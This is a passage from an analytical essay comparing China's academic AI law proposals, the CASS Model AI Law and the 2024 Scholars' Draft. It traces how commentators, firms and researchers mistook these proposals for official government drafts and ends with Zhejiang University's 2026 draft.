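Article 95 contains a wider exemption, which covers scientific research, personal and family use, and free, open-source AI. The Central Military Commission would regulate military AI separately. Han said in the symposium that if the law covered pure research, university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data quality rules. Han also said that people who release open-source models have little control over what others do with them. Han would still regulate development intended to produce a product for others.

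The open-source exemption is hard to reconcile with Article 50. A company could train a foundation model large enough to count as critical AI, release it for free, and apparently have none of the duties that apply to critical AI. The model's size and possible uses would be the same if the company charged for it. The drafters could have closed this gap by limiting the exemption to models below the critical threshold.

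Fines for less serious violations are the same as in the Model AI Law, up to RMB 1 million for a company that refuses to correct a breach. In serious cases, Article 82 raises the maximum to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and the authorities can temporarily bar the managers responsible from senior posts. Article 93 allows reduced penalties, or none, for companies that run an effective compliance system, cooperate with investigators and correct the problem. The same leniency can apply to criminal penalties if the company and the people responsible also admit guilt.

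### Supervision by existing departments

The Scholars' Draft creates no national AI authority. Article 58 sets up a mechanism to coordinate national strategy, risk supervision and the writing of detailed rules. Article 59 leaves supervision to the departments of the State Council and local governments, each within its existing area of responsibility. The draft calls them collectively "the main oversight departments for AI", which a quick reader could mistake for the name of a single agency.

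Cheng's essay explains this choice by arguing that general-purpose models are used in too many fields to fit within any one regulator's remit, so the law should leave room for institutions to change later. In the same symposium, Zhou Hui defended the Model AI Law's single authority as a way to avoid overlapping regulation. Article 58 does little to prevent such overlap, because it does not specify who would run the coordination mechanism or settle disagreements between departments. But the government could set up the mechanism without taking powers from any existing agency, which makes it easier to adopt than the National AI Office.

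### The two drafts compared

The table uses version 1.0 of the Model AI Law, from August 2023, in DigiChina's translation.

| | Model AI Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new National AI Office | Existing departments, with a coordination mechanism |
| Prior permission | Permit for anything on the negative list | Only where other laws require a licence |
| Who carries extra duties | Developers and providers of listed products; all foundation model developers | Developers and providers of critical AI, including large foundation models; developers of general-purpose AI |
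| Open source | State encouragement, no exemption | Free open-source AI exempt |
| Maximum company fine | RMB 50 million or 4% of the previous year's revenue | RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

The Scholars' Draft has lighter entry rules than the Model AI Law but a higher maximum fine, with a percentage limit of 5% of revenue instead of 4%. If Qinghe had revenue of RMB 2 billion, this limit would be RMB 100 million under the Scholars' Draft and RMB 80 million under the Model AI Law. For a company with revenue of RMB 500 million, the figures would be RMB 25 million and RMB 20 million, both below the drafts' fixed limit of RMB 50 million. Neither draft specifies whether the percentage limit or the fixed limit applies. If the higher one applies, the maximum fines would differ only for companies with revenue above RMB 1 billion, where 5% exceeds RMB 50 million.

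Wang and colleagues describe the Model AI Law as centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft as flexible and tiered. They were not neutral, since they were drafters of a later version of the Model AI Law, but they describe the rival text generously. They are right about the regulator and the permits, but "flexible" fits the general duties less well, because the Scholars' Draft requires a risk assessment before launch even for low-risk products.

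The 2024 Scholars' Draft also treats AI in "special application domains" as a second regulated class beside critical AI. Its chapter on these domains sets short rules for nine subjects, including courts, medicine, self-driving cars and social media bots. The two classes overlap, so a medical system that affected patients' lives could fall under both sets of rules.

McLellan and colleagues compared the Scholars' Draft with version 2.0 of the Model AI Law and emphasised the similarities more than the differences. Both drafts match the level of regulation to the risk and build on existing rules and technical standards. Zheng adds in the Beihang symposium that both organise their support for the industry around algorithms, computing power and data.

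The drafts had also become more alike by the time of these comparisons. According to Zhou Hui's essay, version 2.0 required filing only from providers above a certain number of users and exempted companies that only do research and development from filing. It also allowed reduced liability, under certain conditions, for those who offer free, open-source AI. But it kept the permit requirement for listed activities and a national authority in charge of AI.

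Zheng expected an eventual AI law to be "coarse rather than fine" and to leave many questions to later legislation. If so, lawmakers might not adopt the detailed procedures in either draft, even where they agreed with its general approach.

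## How the drafts came to be read as official

English-language readers could learn within days that neither text came from the government. Three days after CASS released the Model AI Law in August 2023, Trivium China called it hypothetical and told subscribers, "This isn't an official draft written by policymakers". In Graham Webster and Zhou's forum, which DigiChina published on 23 August, Webster introduced the text as a scholars' draft and said its connection to any eventual law was uncertain.

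Specialist services were just as careful with the Scholars' Draft. Akin Gump's tracker entry of 16 March 2024, the day the draft was released, credited the draft to law schools and added that the timing of a law was uncertain. The Capitol Forum, a subscription news service, identified the authors at the start of its headline, *Chinese Academics Recommend AI Act Should Give Government Power to Remove Questionable Technology* (2024). MLex did the same two days later in *Chinese experts produce proposal for law to balance AI development, security needs* (2024).

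Most of the misreadings came later, and they involve three kinds of mistake. Some writers called an academic text a government draft. Some took such a text as a sign that a law was close. Others said "China's AI law" included something that only one of the drafts contained, such as a national AI authority. The few documented examples are a software company's blog, a speaker's blog, a consultancy's briefing, a dissertation and a handful of academic papers. They show how the mistakes happen, but not that the mistakes were widespread.

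### How the label gets lost

Both texts are labeled as proposals, not as 草案 (a bill) or 征求意见稿 (an agency's draft for comment). Both groups also left the effective date blank. The blank date confirms that neither text is in force, but it doesn't show that either is academic, since an official bill can leave the date blank too.

The confusion starts with the English title of Zhang and colleagues' text, which opens with "Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China", followed by a note in brackets that scholars drafted it as a suggestion. Anyone who cuts the brackets is left with the name of a statute that doesn't exist. The first article adds to the confusion because it opens by invoking the Constitution, as a real law would.

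CSET, which published the translation, introduced Zhang and colleagues' text as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law" that had "circulated among legal scholars". Scholars wrote the text, but together these phrases suggest an early version of the government's bill that scholars were passing around. Each phrase is defensible on its own, since the text was preliminary and the State Council had proposed a law, but "a draft written by legal scholars" would have avoided the problem. The note misleads only readers who stop there, because the full title appears directly below it and the translation lists all seven drafters.

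*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) is an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The title identifies the text as a scholars' draft, but the entry gives its status as "Proposed 2024-03-16", credits it to "an authority not tracked by name in AGORA", and links to an "official source". These look like standard fields designed for bills and regulations. "Proposed" isn't false in the ordinary sense, since the scholars did propose a law, but "authority" is harder to defend, because seven academics and researchers acting on their own have no power to propose legislation.

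The Model AI Law had a similar problem in April 2024, when Global Times ran the headline "China issues upgraded AI model law". The headline is misleading because "China issues" sounds like an act of state, and "AI model law" can be read as a law on AI models rather than a model law on AI. The article corrects the headline by crediting academic institutes in its opening and describing version 2.0 as "proposed by experts". However, it also quotes an economist, Liu Gang, who said the new version made the legal boundaries easier for companies to follow, as though they were already bound by it.

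Beijing Normal University also wrote that "China Released" version 1.0, though it kept "Expert Draft" in the headline and named the CASS team in the first sentence. The headline of Trivium China's *The potential impact of China's draft AI laws* (2024) could also refer to government bills, but the text immediately describes the drafts as unofficial "mock drafts" by two groups of scholars.

### Academic texts presented as government drafts

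The clearest case is Truyo's *China's Proposed AI Law and the EU AI Act*, a blog post of 13 June 2024 from a company that sells AI governance software. It wrongly presents version 2.0 of the Model AI Law as official, stating that "China has introduced" it and calling it "draft legislation". It also compares the text point by point with the European Union's AI Act, which it describes as "the other major international regulation". The post never mentions CASS or any scholars, although Global Times had reported two months earlier that academic institutes were behind version 2.0.

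In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (February 2025), Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that China might promulgate a comprehensive AI law, "which has been circulated in draft since 2023". The paper cites CSET's translation of the Scholars' Draft, which dates from March 2024. This case is more mixed because the reference list gives the draft's full title, including "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", although Caputo's sentence leaves out that label.

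Later in the essay, Caputo correctly attributes the 2023 text to CASS and adds that "the official version of the law has not been released". That is true, but "the official version" implies that the CASS text was an unofficial version of the same law. The two academic drafts differ on whether to create a new regulator and whether companies need permits, so they cannot both be early versions of one government text.

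*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (October 2024) blurs the distinction between official and scholarly drafts in another way. Citing the DigiChina forum, it says that both the State Council and CASS "have announced intentions" of working towards a national AI law. According to the forum, however, the State Council had announced that it would draft a law, while a CASS team had published a text for lawmakers to consult. The paper does repeat the forum's warning that the outcome was uncertain.

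### Expecting a law soon

The same paper includes a table of Chinese AI laws and regulations, most of them already in force. The last row lists a draft AI law, "Expected in 2024/2025", and names the State Council as the issuing body. The State Council had listed the bill only as a preparatory item. Three months before the paper appeared, Geopolitechs had concluded that a law was at least two or three years away.

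Caputo also expected change, listing China in the essay's abstract among the jurisdictions "set to enact or revise laws governing frontier AI" in 2025. Caputo ends the discussion of the CASS draft by predicting that something on overall regulation was likely "soon". Three months later, the State Council published a legislative plan that no longer listed the AI law. Caputo had reasons besides the academic drafts to expect a change, including China's 2023 rules on generative AI.

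Oxford Analytica's briefing *China's AI law would focus on industry applications* draws the inference more directly. The consultancy's summary states that a draft law "signals the core focus of a forthcoming Chinese AI legislation". "Forthcoming" was fair while the law was on the State Council's agenda, but the summary omits who wrote the draft, which readers need to know to judge how strong the signal was.

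Akin Gump, which had labelled both drafts correctly, made a related error in its tracker, stating that the State Council "will submit the draft AI Law" to the Standing Committee in 2024. The State Council's plan again listed the bill as preparatory and did not commit to submitting it that year. The tracker entry is dated 16 April, the day version 2.0 came out, but the State Council did not issue its plan until May, so the firm must have written or revised the text later. The entry did distinguish the government's draft, which it noted was not public, from version 2.0, which it described as an expert suggestion draft.

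Some writers mistook an entry in the State Council's plans for a draft text. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) reports that the plans for 2023 and 2024 included "drafts of a national AI law", but the plans contained only the name of a bill. The mistake is easy to understand because the State Council itself used the phrase "draft AI law".

By June 2026, China still had no AI law. Zhang (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* that a growing number of court cases had increased demand for a comprehensive legal framework.

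### One draft's contents credited to "China's AI law"

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du 2025), a doctoral dissertation dated 7 March 2025, lists an "Artificial Intelligence Law (draft under development)" in its section on China's binding legislation. The law's "key features" are said to include a "dedicated National AI Office" and negative lists. Du gives no source for these features, but both match the Model AI Law. DigiChina's translation of version 1.0 of that draft uses the name National AI Office, whereas the Scholars' Draft leaves supervision to existing departments. Du also expected the law to sort AI into prohibited, high-risk and general categories, which neither version 1.0 nor the Scholars' Draft does.

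Du knew that the academic texts existed, since the dissertation lists both a few paragraphs later as "Expert-led Proposals" among China's non-binding guidelines. That classification is correct, but the dissertation also treats provisions from one of the drafts as features of the coming law. The passage does refer accurately to "proposals for" a National AI Office, but the heading "Upcoming Comprehensive Legislation" makes the office sound like government policy.

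Oxford Analytica's briefing has sections on a negative list and an AI regulator, which again suggests that it is based on the Model AI Law, but its headline describes what "China's AI law" would do. The Scholars' Draft has no negative list and no new regulator, so someone who had read only that draft could have written an equally confident headline about a different law.

The negative list also changed meaning as people passed it on. In the Truyo post, the company's president, Dan Clarke, complains that "if it's not on the list, you can't do it" without difficulty. The reverse is true, since products on the list need a permit and the rest need at most a filing. The same post later wrongly describes the list as a set of prohibited activities. The Digital Speaker's *Navigating the AI Maze*, a blog by a professional speaker, presents the list as one of four areas China was focusing on and says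 it covers "forbidden areas". This is weaker evidence of the error, because the post mentions the list separately from the comprehensive AI law and doesn't claim that the law contains it.

### A proposal from delegates

Another report confused delegates to the National People's Congress (NPC) with the legislature itself. On 26 June 2025, Jeremy Werner wrote for BABL AI, an AI auditing company, about a proposal by NPC delegates for a comprehensive AI law. The headline of Werner (2025), *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, attributes the proposal to the whole congress. The first sentence correctly names "representatives" of the NPC, but the next paragraph again attributes it to the NPC as a body. Delegates put forward hundreds of bills a year, and a proposal from some of them doesn't commit the others. The law firm HSF Kramer dates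 the proposal to 24 June and attributes it to NPC representatives.

According to Werner, the delegates wanted the law to have four classes: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency risks and low-risk systems. This scheme is closer to the EU's AI Act than to either academic draft. By mid-2025, a hurried reader could therefore mistake any of at least three competing outlines for "China's AI law".

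Werner's November 2025 update, which left the headline unchanged, describes the amended Cybersecurity Law as a strategic shift away from a standalone AI law. This overcorrects, because AI legislation was still in the Standing Committee's plan for 2025. *AI Governance in Higher Education* notes that the State Council's plan also called for "legislative efforts for the healthy development of AI", though it no longer named a law. In May 2026 the State Council promised comprehensive legislation.

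### The case for reading the drafts as signals

Readers had good reasons to take the drafts seriously. The State Council had put an AI law on its agenda before either text appeared, and the drafters had connections to the people who would write it. MLex reported that government advisers on AI legislation helped write version 2.0 of the Model AI Law. Global Times reported that all the scholars behind the 2024 text had experience of legislative work, and that Zhang Linghan was one of only two Chinese experts on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. MLex's March 2024 report said that officials had prompted the writing of the Scholars' Draft, though neither Global Times nor Akin Gump mentioned this.

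Global Times also noted that scholars provide two or three drafts before an important law passes, and Webster pointed out that such drafts sometimes influence the official text. On this view, the drafts show what lawmakers are likely to consider. McLellan and colleagues treated them as a guide to "likely priorities", and in Webster and Zhou's forum Hunter Dorwart called the first draft an "important window" into policymakers' possible approach. Qiheng Chen went further and took it to suggest that the eventual law would cover both single-purpose and general-purpose models.

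The argument does not help predict when a law will come. Even if scholars' drafts come before every important law, that does not show how many drafts lead nowhere or how long the successful ones take. China's privacy law took effect 16 years after a CASS team finished its draft. CASS published new versions of the Model AI Law in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but no official draft had followed by November 2026.

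The argument is stronger on content, and Wang Hongyu's July 2024 speech is one way to test it. Geopolitechs treated the speech as the view of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, which must approve such appearances by its officials. Like Zhang Linghan, Wang argued that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. But Zhang took that line from a 2023 report on Premier Li Qiang, so the shared phrase shows that both were following the leadership, not that the commission was following the draft.

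Wang preferred to interpret existing law first, including on copyright in training data, for which the Scholars' Draft creates a new exception. Wang would also have left particular uses, such as connected vehicles, to separate rules, whereas the draft gives special domains their own chapter. MLex described the legislature's approach as "tolerant, cautious and gradual" and reported a need for more consensus. Wang's speech was a better guide than either draft to when a law might come.

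In its 2026 plan, the State Council promises rules on data, computing power and algorithms, the same three subjects around which both drafts organise their support for industry. This is some evidence for the signal theory, but Chinese policy documents commonly group these subjects together, so the overlap could have arisen without the scholars' influence. Nobody outside the drafting offices can tell how much the drafts have contributed until an official text is available for comparison.

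### Zhejiang University's 2026 draft

On 24 September 2026, Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School and its institute for digital rule of law issued another academic draft with two legislative research institutes, one of them also part of the university. None of the four has the power to submit a bill. *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), from the Chengdu news outlet Red Star News, reports that the team spent nearly six months on the text and cut it from 174 articles to 99 over five rounds of revision. The researchers visited more than 20 companies and exchanged views with government ministries. They were also working on drafts of two local regulations for Hangzhou, one of them on the AI industry, which could bring their ideas into local law.

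Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the digital rule of law institute, told Red Star News that AI is risky when a system's abilities, the reliability of its judgement and the tasks people give it do not match. The draft rates ability and reliability on four levels and tasks on three. A system that can carry out a long series of actions without supervision but often fails to detect abnormal data might be suitable for sorting documents, but not for a job on which someone's physical safety depends. Sun would move a poorly performing system to simpler work instead of scrapping it. Some uses would be banned whatever their rating.

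Companies would have to assess each version of a system for its particular use and reassess it when either changed. Sun acknowledged that the team still had to decide how to test a system's reliability, how large a mismatch would count as a failure, and how the results would affect liability for harm.

Chinese media kept the "suggestion draft" label. Red Star News used 专家建议稿 ("expert suggestion draft") in its headline and repeated at the end of the article that version 1.0 was an academic proposal. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), published on 16 October, shortened this to 建议稿 ("suggestion draft") in the headline and gave the full title in the text. The only imprecise wording is in a photo credit in the Red Star article, which calls the event the launch of a scholars' version of an AI 法案, a word that usually means a bill. Foreign media appear not to have covered the draft.
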